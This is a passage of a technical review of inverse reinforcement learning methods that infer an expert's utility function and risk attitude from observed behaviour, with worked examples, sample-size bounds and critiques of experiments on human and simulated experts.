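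If TRACTOR-UL starts from √(2x) instead, the same step gives u ≈ 1.51 and v ≈ 1.58, which is also feasible. The result depends on the starting point, and neither result is close to x⁴/8, which gives u = 0.125 and v ≈ 0.63. If x⁴/8 is the expert's utility, TRACTOR-UL's result correctly explains the choice but is a poor estimate of the utility.

### How much data the guarantees need

For a single candidate utility, Theorem 5.1 asks for a number of expert episodes in each environment of the order of N²H²/ε², and a number of simulator samples of the order of N²·S·A·H⁴/ε². If the guarantee is to hold for many candidates at once, the requirements rise to

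N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ expert episodes and N²·S·A·H⁵·(S + log(S·A·H·N/δ))/ε² simulator samples,

again per environment and apart from constants and logarithms. The following table shows the effect of each quantity on these larger requirements:

| Change | Expert episodes | Simulator samples |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the error ε | × 16 | × 4 |
| Double the horizon H | × 16 | × 32 |
| Double the number of environments N | × 16 | × 4 |
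| Double the slope limit L | × 4 | no change |
| Double the number of states S | no change | × 2 to × 4 |
| Double the number of actions A | no change | × 2 |

Reducing the failure probability δ takes little extra data, because the amount required depends on δ only through a logarithm. Increasing the number of environments N takes much more, because the algorithm adds up N estimates, so each may be wrong by only ε/N.

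Theorem 5.2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, TRACTOR-UL returns a utility whose total non-compatibility is at most ε. The guarantee holds with the larger samples, an exact projection and on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ rounds T. The theorem assumes that the expert's utility respects the slope limit. The set onto which the algorithm projects must include its boundary, so the theorem also allows utilities with flat stretches.

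These are upper bounds from a proof, and they can be far from what an observer needs. For H = 5, L = 10, ε = 0.5 and one environment, the leading term for expert episodes is a million, and the grid spacing in Theorem 5.1 implies 720,000 grid points. The requirement for episodes is large because the proof treats the grid values as unrelated numbers between 0 and H. Using the fact that utilities increase gives a much smaller one. As an earlier section showed, a policy's expected utility is the sum of the steps in U from 0 upwards, each weighted by the probability of reaching its upper end. Suppose the observed share of episodes that reach a given return or more is within t of the true probability at every level. The steps in U are positive and add up to H, so the estimated expected utility is within t·H of the true one for all permitted utilities at once. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality,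 n episodes achieve t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting t·H = ε gives

n = H²·ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, this gives 185 episodes in the same example. It requires no slope limit or grid because the observer can evaluate U directly at the recorded returns. It covers only the expert's side of the comparison, so the observer still needs the simulator samples to estimate what the best policy would achieve.

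More data of either kind helps the observer estimate the set more accurately but does not shrink the set. With unlimited episodes from the two-step environment, CATY-UL could sort every pair (u, v) correctly, but one third of the triangle would remain. TRACTOR-UL would still reach u = 1.1 from one starting point and u = 1.51 from another.

### A money game with 15 people

Lazzati and Metelli tried both algorithms on the answers of the 15 laboratory members mentioned earlier. The participants considered a game with five steps and four levels, starting at the medium level. At each step they could stay, climb or cash in:

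| Level | Stay | Climb | Cash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Medium | €30 | €0 | €60 |
| High | €100 | €0 | €200 |
| Top | €500 | €0 | €1,000 |

Climbing moves the player up one level with probability 1/3, and cashing in moves the player down one level with probability 1/5. Staying at the medium level throughout earns a guaranteed €150. Working backwards through the game shows that a risk-neutral player, who mostly climbs at first, earns about €797 on average.

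Participants described what they would do in 33 situations, each with a level, a step and an amount already earned. For other amounts, the researchers used the answer for the nearest amount in the questionnaire. They also assumed that everyone would climb from the low level and cash in at the last step.

Carelessness alone could produce a count similar to the ten of 15 participants whose answers depended on past earnings. Thirty of the 33 questions belong to groups that differ only in the amount earned, and one mistake in a group makes a participant's answers appear to depend on past earnings. If people who ignored past earnings had a 3.6 per cent chance of a mistake on each of these questions, about two thirds would appear to take earnings into account, since 1 − 0.964³⁰ ≈ 0.67.

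The researchers also used CATY-UL to compare four utilities as explanations of each participant's policy. Three were fixed curves, and the fourth came from the participant's own answers to eight standard gambles. The measure was relative non-compatibility, the share of the highest attainable expected utility that the participant's policy gives up:

| Utility | Average over 15 participants |
|---|---|
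| √(5x) | 13% |
| From standard gambles | 22% |
| x | 28% |
| x²/5 | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli treat the better fit of √(5x) than of the linear utility as evidence that a risk-averse model describes people better, but their measure itself favours concave curves. Even with no risk involved, a policy that earned 72 per cent of what the best policy earned would give up 28 per cent under a linear utility, 15 per cent under a square root and 48 per cent under a square. These figures are close to the averages in the table.

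The result for the standard gambles is more informative. If people maximised the expected utility of their total earnings and answered consistently, the utility from their own gambles should explain their play almost perfectly. Instead, their policies fall on average 22 per cent short of the optimum for that utility. The paper states that √(5x) does better than this personal utility for every participant, but its table contains two exceptions. For participant 10, the gap is only 2 per cent with the personal utility and 25 per cent with √(5x). The paper suggests that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles in a problem with several steps, but errors in the gamble answers or a different decision rule would also fit the data.

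The behaviour of participants 4 and 11 loses at most 1 per cent under each of the four utilities, so it is compatible with a concave, a linear and a convex curve. Real answers therefore show the same ambiguity that arises from observing an expert in a single environment.

The researchers then ran TRACTOR-UL on participant 10's policy for 70 rounds, with L = 10 and step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000. A step size of 100 worked best. Steps of 5 or less barely changed the utility, and 10,000 did worse than 100. The paper gives two reasons for this. The feasible set is large and includes utilities at the edge of the permitted class, which big steps reach sooner, and the projection cancels most of a small change. The theory suggests a smaller value. The step size in the proof is

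α = H·√(H/ε0 − 1)/(2N·√T),

which gives about 6.7 for one environment, 70 rounds and a grid of €10 (0.01 after rescaling), on which all the rewards lie.

In simulations with randomly generated environments, the number of rounds the search needed depended on the number of environments but not on the number of states and actions, though larger environments made each round slower. With several environments, the best step could be much smaller than 100, which Lazzati and Metelli attribute to a smaller feasible set that requires a more careful search. Their appendix gives a best step of 1 for the simulations as a whole. Three of the five simulations changed only the size of the environment, so the number of environments may not fully explain the small step.

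All these runs measure success by non-compatibility. The simulated experts had a known S-shaped utility, convex for low returns and concave for high ones, but the reported curves do not show how close the search came to it. The experiments therefore support the claim that TRACTOR-UL finds compatible utilities, but give no evidence that it recovers the expert's utility.

### Choosing one compatible utility

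One of the utilities found for participant 10 is flat between €1,000 and €3,000. A person with this utility would not care which of the two amounts they won. This curve is consistent with the data, so an observer who finds it implausible needs a reason from outside the data to prefer another.

A Bayesian observer supplies that reason as a prior, a probability distribution over utilities before seeing any behaviour. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) takes this approach. As Lazzati and Metelli describe it, the method turns observed choices into linear constraints on the utility, then approximates the posterior distribution on the feasible set using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits utilities in proportion to their probability. The method was designed to learn utilities in decision trees, where reward comes only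 at the end. A finite-horizon environment can be unfolded into such a tree, with a known return at each endpoint. The tree may be exponentially large, so it would be better to apply the random walk to the constraints on the enlarged state.

The other two rules come from work on unknown rewards. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards. They call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task, because the observer can use it to decide whether to collect more data before acting. In their paper on generalising behaviour, they instead plan with the centroid, the average of the compatible rewards in a bounded region.

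The earlier prediction example with new odds shows how these rules would work for utilities. The expert's original choice leaves the advantage of a1 over a2 in the new environment anywhere between −0.1 and 0.4. If all feasible values of U(0.25), U(0.75) and U(1) have equal weight, their averages are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5, and a1 leads by 0.175 under this average utility. The rules then recommend the following:

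| Rule | Choice in the new environment | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any compatible utility | a1 or a2, depending on the utility | 0.1 for a1, 0.4 for a2 |
| Centroid | a1 | 0.1 |
| Worst case | a1 with probability 0.8, otherwise a2 | 0.08 |

The worst-case rule mixes the actions so that the two possible mistakes lead to equal losses, since 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.8 · 0.1. Its uninformativeness is 0.08.

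For planning, the centroid carries over easily to utilities because expected utility is linear in U. A policy's average expected utility over many candidates equals its expected utility under their average, so planning with the average utility gives the policy with the smallest average loss. A Bayesian observer can use the posterior mean in the same way. The average is also compatible with the expert's behaviour because the feasible set is convex. The worst-case rule does not guarantee this when it is used to choose a function rather than an action. For rewards, Lazzati and Metelli point out that the function with the smallest worst-case distance from all compatible ones need not be compatible itself.

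Averaging over utilities also requires no bounded region, because utilities always lie between 0 and H. Compatible rewards can be arbitrarily large, so an average over all of them does not exist. The difficulty with utilities is defining equal weight. Suppose every increasing list of m values between 0 and H is equally likely. The utility of a return halfway along the grid then has an average of H/2 and a standard deviation of H/(2√(m + 2)). For H = 2, the standard deviation is 0.45 with three values and 0.07 with 199. As the grid becomes finer, the expert becomes almost certain to be close to risk-neutral under this apparently neutral prior. The prior probability that the expert chooses a1 in the two-step environment falls from one third to less than one in a thousand.

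A similar problem occurs with rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstration, and they construct priors that remove this bias. For utilities, no prior can make all policies equally likely if one policy strictly dominates another, because no permitted utility makes the dominated policy optimal. A workable prior would have to describe the shape of the utility curve independently of the grid, for instance through absolute risk aversion at a few returns, with smooth changes between them.

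The worst-case rule needs no prior, but it is harder to compute. With only two policies, the linear program from the earlier section gives the limits. With many policies, the observer must maximise a convex function over the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli describe as computationally hard in general for rewards. Utilities lead to the same kind of maximisation, because the best policy depends on the candidate utility.

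## What if the reward is unknown, or the expert does not maximise expected utility?

An observer who doesn't know the reward can mistake an expert's caution for different goals. Even with a known reward, the observer can go wrong by fitting a utility function to an expert that does not maximise expected utility. In both cases, only some of the expert's choices can distinguish between the competing explanations.

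### When all the reward comes at the end

Suppose that only the last step earns anything, and that the reward there, r(s), depends on the final state s. If a policy ends in s with probability P(s), its expected utility is

Σ P(s) · U(r(s)).

A risk-neutral expert could instead have reward U(r(s))/H in state s, which lies between 0 and 1. Its average return is the same sum divided by H, so the two experts rank all policies identically. Changing the transition probabilities does not tell them apart, because the equality holds for every P.

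The same construction works with any strictly increasing function φ for which φ(0) = 0. An expert with reward φ(r(s)) and utility U(φ⁻¹(x)) assigns the value U(φ⁻¹(φ(r(s)))) = U(r(s)) to each final state. Behaviour therefore reveals only the combination U(r(s)), not U and r separately.

For example, an expert may end up with a blue token, a red token or nothing. Let blue be worth 1 and nothing be worth 0. If the expert finds a red token exactly as good as a 59 per cent chance of a blue one, it may be risk-neutral and value red at 0.59, or it may have the utility function √x and value red at 0.35, since √0.35 ≈ 0.59.

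### Rewards that add up

Adding a second step to the problem can distinguish these two explanations. Suppose the expert chooses between two red tokens, one per step, and a single blue one. The outcomes are certain, so every increasing utility function favours the larger total reward. The risk-neutral expert takes the two red tokens, which are worth 1.18 to it, while the cautious expert takes the blue one because two reds are worth only 0.70 to it.

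Longer episodes allow finer comparisons. If the cautious expert chooses three reds over one blue, red is worth at least 1/3. If it chooses three blues over eight reds, red is worth at most 3/8. The observer then knows that U reaches 59 per cent of U(1) at a return between 1/3 and 3/8, which rules out a linear utility.

The unit of reward remains arbitrary. If the observer multiplies every reward by c > 0 and replaces U with V(x) = U(x/c), then

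V(c·r1 + … + c·rH) = U(r1 + … + rH),

so nothing changes in any episode. The absolute risk aversion of V at x is A(x/c)/c, where A is that of U. Doubling all rewards therefore halves absolute risk aversion at the corresponding return. Relative risk aversion stays the same, because x · A(x/c)/c = (x/c) · A(x/c). An observer who infers both functions should fix a unit, such as one blue token, before comparing how cautious two experts are.

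All this assumes that a second red token earns as much as the first. If the reward may depend on what the expert already holds, the observer can again attribute the expert's caution to the reward. In Bäuerle and Rieder's enlarged process, for instance, any risk-sensitive expert behaves like a risk-neutral one whose only reward is the utility of its final total.

If the reward depends only on the state, the action and the step, an observer who does not know the reward can still learn from choices that vary with the past. By the earlier argument about past reward, an expert that strictly prefers different actions after different histories cannot have a linear or exponential utility under any such reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved a related result, that most risk-sensitive objectives cannot be expressed as the expected total of a reward of this kind.

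When the reward is unknown, we can infer nothing about an expert's attitude to risk from observing it in one environment if its action depends only on the state and the step. A reward of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action would give it a return of H for certain, so its policy would be optimal under every permitted utility.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that econometricians treat apparent randomness in behaviour as a response to parts of the state that only the decision maker observes. If the expert responds to hidden parts of the state that are related to past reward, an observer could mistake that response for the effect of a curved utility function.

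### Shaping that removes or adds risk

A tempting shortcut is to learn the reward from a risk-neutral expert and then use it to infer the utility of a cautious one. Potential shaping can ruin this plan. When the reward depends only on state and action, shaping has to use the expected next potential:

r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a)·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let e_t be the expected next potential at step t minus the potential of the state that actually follows. The term added at step t is then Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) + e_t. The potentials cancel in pairs over the episode, so a return of G becomes

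G − Φ(s0) + e_0 + e_1 + … + e_(H−1).

Each e_t has mean zero for every state and action, so this form of shaping also leaves risk-neutral behaviour unchanged. But the e_t vary from episode to episode and change the return distribution.

Suppose that a safe action leads to state m, where the expert earns 0.4. A gamble leads with equal probability to x, where it earns 1, or to y, where it earns 0. Choose the potentials 0.4, 1 and 0 for m, x and y, and 0 for the start. At the first step, the shaped reward is 0.4 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, and at the second step it is 0 everywhere:

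| Action | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gamble | 1 or 0, with equal probability | 0.5 for certain |

A risk-neutral expert gambles under both rewards, so its behaviour cannot show which is correct. An expert with utility √x plays safe, because √0.4 ≈ 0.63 exceeds 0.5. To an observer who uses the shaped reward, this expert appears to have turned down a certain 0.5 for a certain 0.4, which no permitted utility explains. If an expert gambles, its choice implies that U(0.4) ≤ ½·U(1), but the observer learns nothing about U, because every permitted utility seems to favour that choice.

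Shaping can also create risk. Suppose x and y both earn 0.5. The second action then gives 0.5 for certain, and every expert takes it. If the potentials are −0.5 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 for m, the shaped return of that action is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The observer thinks the expert preferred this gamble to a certain 0.4, concludes that U(0.4) ≤ ½·U(1), and wrongly excludes the square-root utility. Shaping with the potential of the actual next state avoids both errors, because every e_t is then zero, but it requires a reward that depends on that state.

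Learning the reward and the utility function from the same expert can hide the expert's attitude to risk. If the observer first finds a reward under which the expert's policy has the highest average return, and then looks for utilities that fit this reward, the linear utility always fits. This is true however cautious the expert is, because the reward found in the first step already accounts for the caution.

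### Methods that try to infer more than the utility

Lazzati and Metelli leave open the problem of learning the reward and the utility together. Its difficulty depends on how much the observer assumes about the way the expert chooses actions to pursue its goals.

Without further assumptions, an expert's reward and decision procedure cannot both be inferred from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. For example, the same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational agent that wants exactly what it does, or from a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants the opposite. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. Requiring U to be increasing rules out an expert that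 prefers less reward, but the inferred reward could still have the wrong values.

Some wrong assumptions about how the expert makes decisions do more harm than others. In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate found that an observer who assumes the wrong temperature for a softmax expert can still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can distort that ranking. Treating a cautious expert as risk-neutral is also harmful. In the token example, it leads the observer to value red at 0.59 and to predict the wrong choice between two reds and one blue.

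Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) inferred costs together with a coherent risk measure, one of a family of criteria ranging from the average cost to the worst case. They tested ten people in a simulated driving game, where their model predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral one. Singh and colleagues extended the method in 2018. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) write in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* that the 2018 work identifies the risk measure in a one-period problem under certain assumptions, including a known and strictly convex cost. They considered the general question largely unresolved.

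*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead fixes the risk measure in advance and infers a probability distribution for the reward of each state and action. Its method penalises a reward to the extent that the expert's returns fail to first-order stochastically dominate those of the policy being learned, and it also penalises distance from a prior distribution. As written, this loss is zero if the reward for every state and action follows the prior. Like a constant reward, that solution explains nothing about the expert, and the paper does not claim to recover the true reward uniquely.

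In one test, a cautious agent on a five-by-five grid can go to a corner with a reliable reward or to one whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. It picks the reliable corner in nine of ten episodes, and the method correctly infers that the other corner's reward has a high variance. A risk-neutral agent would also avoid that corner if its average reward were lower, so the observer can treat avoidance as evidence of variance only because the method assumes a cautious agent.

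An independent measurement of reward would help. Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from the movements of freely exploring mice and compared them with recorded dopamine levels. Average inferred reward and average dopamine had a correlation of about 0.3, which is modest support for the inferred rewards even if dopamine is a good measure of what the mice were seeking.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility in 1953. It consists of two choices, with prizes here in millions of dollars:

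| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 for certain | 5 with probability 10%, 1 with 89%, 0 with 1% |
| Second | 1 with probability 11%, otherwise 0 | 5 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. With U(0) = 0, the first requires U(1) ≥ 0.10·U(5) + 0.89·U(1), or

0.11·U(1) ≥ 0.10·U(5),

while the second requires 0.10·U(5) ≥ 0.11·U(1). No utility function fits if both preferences are strict.

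An observer who sees only the chosen options may miss the conflict. A utility with U(1) = (10/11)·U(5) satisfies both inequalities by making the expert indifferent both times. The feasible sets therefore intersect, and their intersection fixes the ratio of U(1) to U(5) exactly. The observer would mistake a violation of the model for an unusually precise measurement. Making the second gamble slightly worse exposes the error. If the expert still takes B when the chance of 5 is only 9.5 per cent, then 0.095·U(5) ≥ 0.11·U(1) ≥ 0.10·U(5), which is impossible.

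The timing of decisions can hide the conflict completely. Suppose a random draw comes before any choice. With probability 0.89, the expert receives a fixed prize of 1 in the first problem or 0 in the second. Otherwise, it chooses between a certain 1 and a 10/11 chance of 5. The overall odds match the table. But when the expert chooses, its options and accumulated reward are the same in both problems, so an expert that considers only its current position will act the same way in both.

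### Curved utility or distorted probability?

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced, can explain the Allais choices. It replaces the probability q of doing at least as well as some outcome with a weight w(q), where w rises from 0 to 1. A gamble that returns x with probability q and a lower return y otherwise has the value

w(q)·U(x) + (1 − w(q))·U(y).

In the first Allais choice, the outcome 1 in option B gets the weight w(0.99) − w(0.10). Taking A there and B in the second choice then requires

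(1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10))·U(1) > w(0.10)·U(5) > w(0.11)·U(1).

Some values of U(1) and U(5) satisfy this if 1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10), which means that a rise in probability from 99 to 100 per cent matters more to the expert than a rise from 10 to 11 per cent.

With two unknown functions, a single gamble becomes ambiguous. Suppose that the expert finds an even gamble on 1 or 0 exactly as good as a certain 0.4. This implies only that

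U(0.4)/U(1) = w(½).

The expert may weight probabilities correctly and have a curved utility such as x^0.756, which gives 0.4 a utility of about ½. Or it may have a linear utility and give an even chance a weight of 0.4.

More standard gambles of this type do not help. Suppose the second expert uses w(q) = q^1.32. For a gamble that returns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, the first expert's certainty equivalent is the g that solves g^0.756 = q, which is q^1.32. The second expert's is w(q), which is the same for every q. In general, if φ is strictly increasing from 0 to 1 and U(1) = 1, replacing U with φ(U) and w with φ(w) leaves the condition w(q) = U(g) unchanged. Gambles that return 0 or 1 therefore reveal only how U and w combine.

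An observer who ignores probability weighting will attribute its effects to the utility. When H = 2, the expert with linear utility and weight q^1.32 switches at q ≈ 0.592 in each of the three gambles that determine U(1). The formula then gives U(1) ≈ 1.36 instead of 1, which makes the expert look risk-averse. The consistency check from the same section measures U(0.75) in two ways and gives about 1.09 and 1.13. These values conflict, but an expert that makes small mistakes could easily produce such a gap.

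Wakker and Deneffe found a way around the problem in 1996. Their trade-off method compares two gambles with the same probability instead of a gamble and a certain return. Let the higher outcome always have probability ½, and find the x1 at which the expert is indifferent between "x1 or 0" and "0.5 or 0.2". Then

w(½)·(U(x1) − U(0.5)) = (1 − w(½))·(U(0.2) − U(0)).

Next, find the x2 at which it is indifferent between "x2 or 0" and "x1 or 0.2". The right-hand side is the same as before, so

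U(x2) − U(x1) = U(x1) − U(0.5).

The unknown weight no longer appears. With H = 3, which is large enough to allow these returns, the linear expert gives x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 1.1, two equal steps of 0.3. The expert with utility x^0.756 gives 0.855 and 1.25, so the second step is longer than the first. After measuring U this way, the observer can use standard gambles to find w.

Prospect theory adds a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fitted models of this kind to sequential behaviour. They showed how to compute the gradient of the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour, which lets a program adjust the model's parameters step by step, and tested the method in a grid world. A good fit does not make the parameters identifiable, since the two experts above would fit the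 same even gamble equally well.

### Evidence from insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays. Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of a claim and would pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The lower deductible saves it only $25 on average. The household may be risk-averse, or it may treat the 5 per cent chance as if it were 10 per cent.

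A second choice separates the explanations. With linear utility and a weight of 0.10, the household would pay 0.10 · $250 = $25 to reduce the deductible further, from $500 to $250. For an exponential utility with absolute risk aversion A and a claim probability μ, the most it would pay to go from deductible D to d is

(1/A) · ln[(1 − μ + μ·e^(A·D))/(1 − μ + μ·e^(A·d))].

With A = 0.001 per dollar, this is about $50 for the first reduction and about $18 for the second. The utility function's curvature matters most for large losses, whereas distorting the probability raises the value of every dollar of cover equally.

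Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, estimated both effects from real deductible choices in car and home insurance. They found that households behaved as if small claim probabilities were substantially larger than they are, and that this distortion was an important part of their aversion to risk. Neither loss aversion nor disappointment aversion, in the forms they tested, could explain the pattern alone. An observer who assumes expected utility would attribute the distortion to the utility curve, which could then mispredict choices at other probabilities. Choices alone do not exclude the possibility that the households were simply mistaken about how often they would claim.

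### Experts that look at the worst cases

Some experts may judge a policy by its bad outcomes alone. Conditional value-at-risk at level κ is the average cost in the worst fraction κ of cases. With κ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and smaller values describe more cautious experts. Cheng and colleagues study weighted averages of such measures when each state also has an unknown cost between 0 and 1.

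Suppose that action a1 costs 0.5 with probability ½ and a2 costs 1 with probability 0.2, and that both otherwise cost nothing. An expert with κ = 0.1 compares the average costs in the worst 10% of cases, which are 0.5 for a1 and 1 for a2, so it takes a1. An expert with κ = 0.5 compares the averages over the worst half of cases. The average for a1 is still 0.5, but the worst half for a2 includes a 0.3 chance of no cost, which lowers its average to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so this expert takes a2.

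If the middle cost c is also unknown, a single comparison again reveals only a combination of the unknowns. An expert is indifferent between a certain cost of c and a cost of 1 with probability q when c = q/κ, or q = cκ. An expert that switches at q = 0.2 may have c = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, or c = 0.2 and κ = 1. A second comparison, with a 10 per cent chance of c in place of the certain cost, distinguishes these cases. Provided κ is at least 0.1, the expert compares 0.1·c/κ with q/κ and switches at q = 0.1·c, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The observer can therefore learn c from the second comparison and then κ from the first.

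Cheng and colleagues prove a more general result for a finite list of candidates that includes the expert. If there are at least three states with different costs and at least two actions, and the weights on the worst cases stay bounded, then for any two candidates there is an environment where their best actions differ. Three different costs are necessary because with only two, every candidate prefers the action less likely to incur the higher cost. A similar theorem covers infinite horizons, where the discount factor is also unknown. There, the expert reapplies its risk measure to future costs at each step, so, unlike most people in Lazzati and Metelli's questionnaire, it never lets past costs affect its choices.

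To find the expert on the list, the observer gives each candidate a weight that falls with its regret. Regret is the extra risk, as measured by that candidate, of the expert's actual choices compared with the best ones. Even with randomly drawn environments, all the weight eventually moves to the true candidate. The observer can speed this up by choosing the environment in which the two leading candidates differ most. In simulations with 36 candidates, random environments took up to 5,000 rounds, and designed ones took far fewer. If the costs are known, one environment can be enough in principle, since for any list of L candidates there is a choice among L options in which a different option is best under each candidate.

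Cheng and colleagues also tried a list of 21 evenly spaced candidates from 0.1 to 0.9, which did not include the expert's true κ of 0.24. With designed questions, the procedure settled on what they describe as the closest candidate, while with random questions it did not settle on any. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between the neighbouring candidates, 0.22 and 0.26, so failing to decide is a reasonable outcome.

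### Experts that give noisy answers

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for mistakes and for a wider class of criteria. A distortion riskmetric reweights the probabilities of losses with a function h. Unlike w, h need not be increasing, so the class also includes measures of spread, such as the distance between two percentiles. A distortion riskmetric does not apply a curved utility function to the losses themselves, so the class includes an expected-utility expert only if that expert is risk-neutral.

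Liu and colleagues prove that any two riskmetrics rank some pair of gambles differently, unless one is a positive multiple of the other. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary in the same way. A finite set of questions is therefore enough to distinguish a finite list of candidates. The expert need only choose its preferred option with a probability that stays above some fixed level greater than one half. After each answer, the observer raises the probability of the candidates that agree with it and lowers that of the others. Most questions test the two most probable candidates against each other, and a few test a random pair.

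The error eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, but the theorem guarantees little in practice. With the experiments' settings (19 candidates, a learning rate of 0.2 and 1 per cent random questions) and an expert that answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, the bound on the error at 95 per cent confidence drops below 1 only after about 200 billion questions. The bound is so loose because the proof uses only the rare random questions that compare the true candidate with a particular rival. In the simulations, which used gambles built from the past returns of 100 American stocks, about 100 questions were enough for a preliminary answer, even when the simulated expert chose its preferred option only 60 per cent of the time.

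Candidates with similar functions h are much harder to separate, because the upper limit on how well a question can distinguish them scales with the square of the distance between them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a list of clearly different types, but such a list is more likely to omit the expert's own risk metric. In one simulation, the expert's metric was its average loss between the 60th and 90th percentiles, which was not on the list. The probability assigned to another candidate, the average loss between the 70th and 90th percentiles, still rose to 1.
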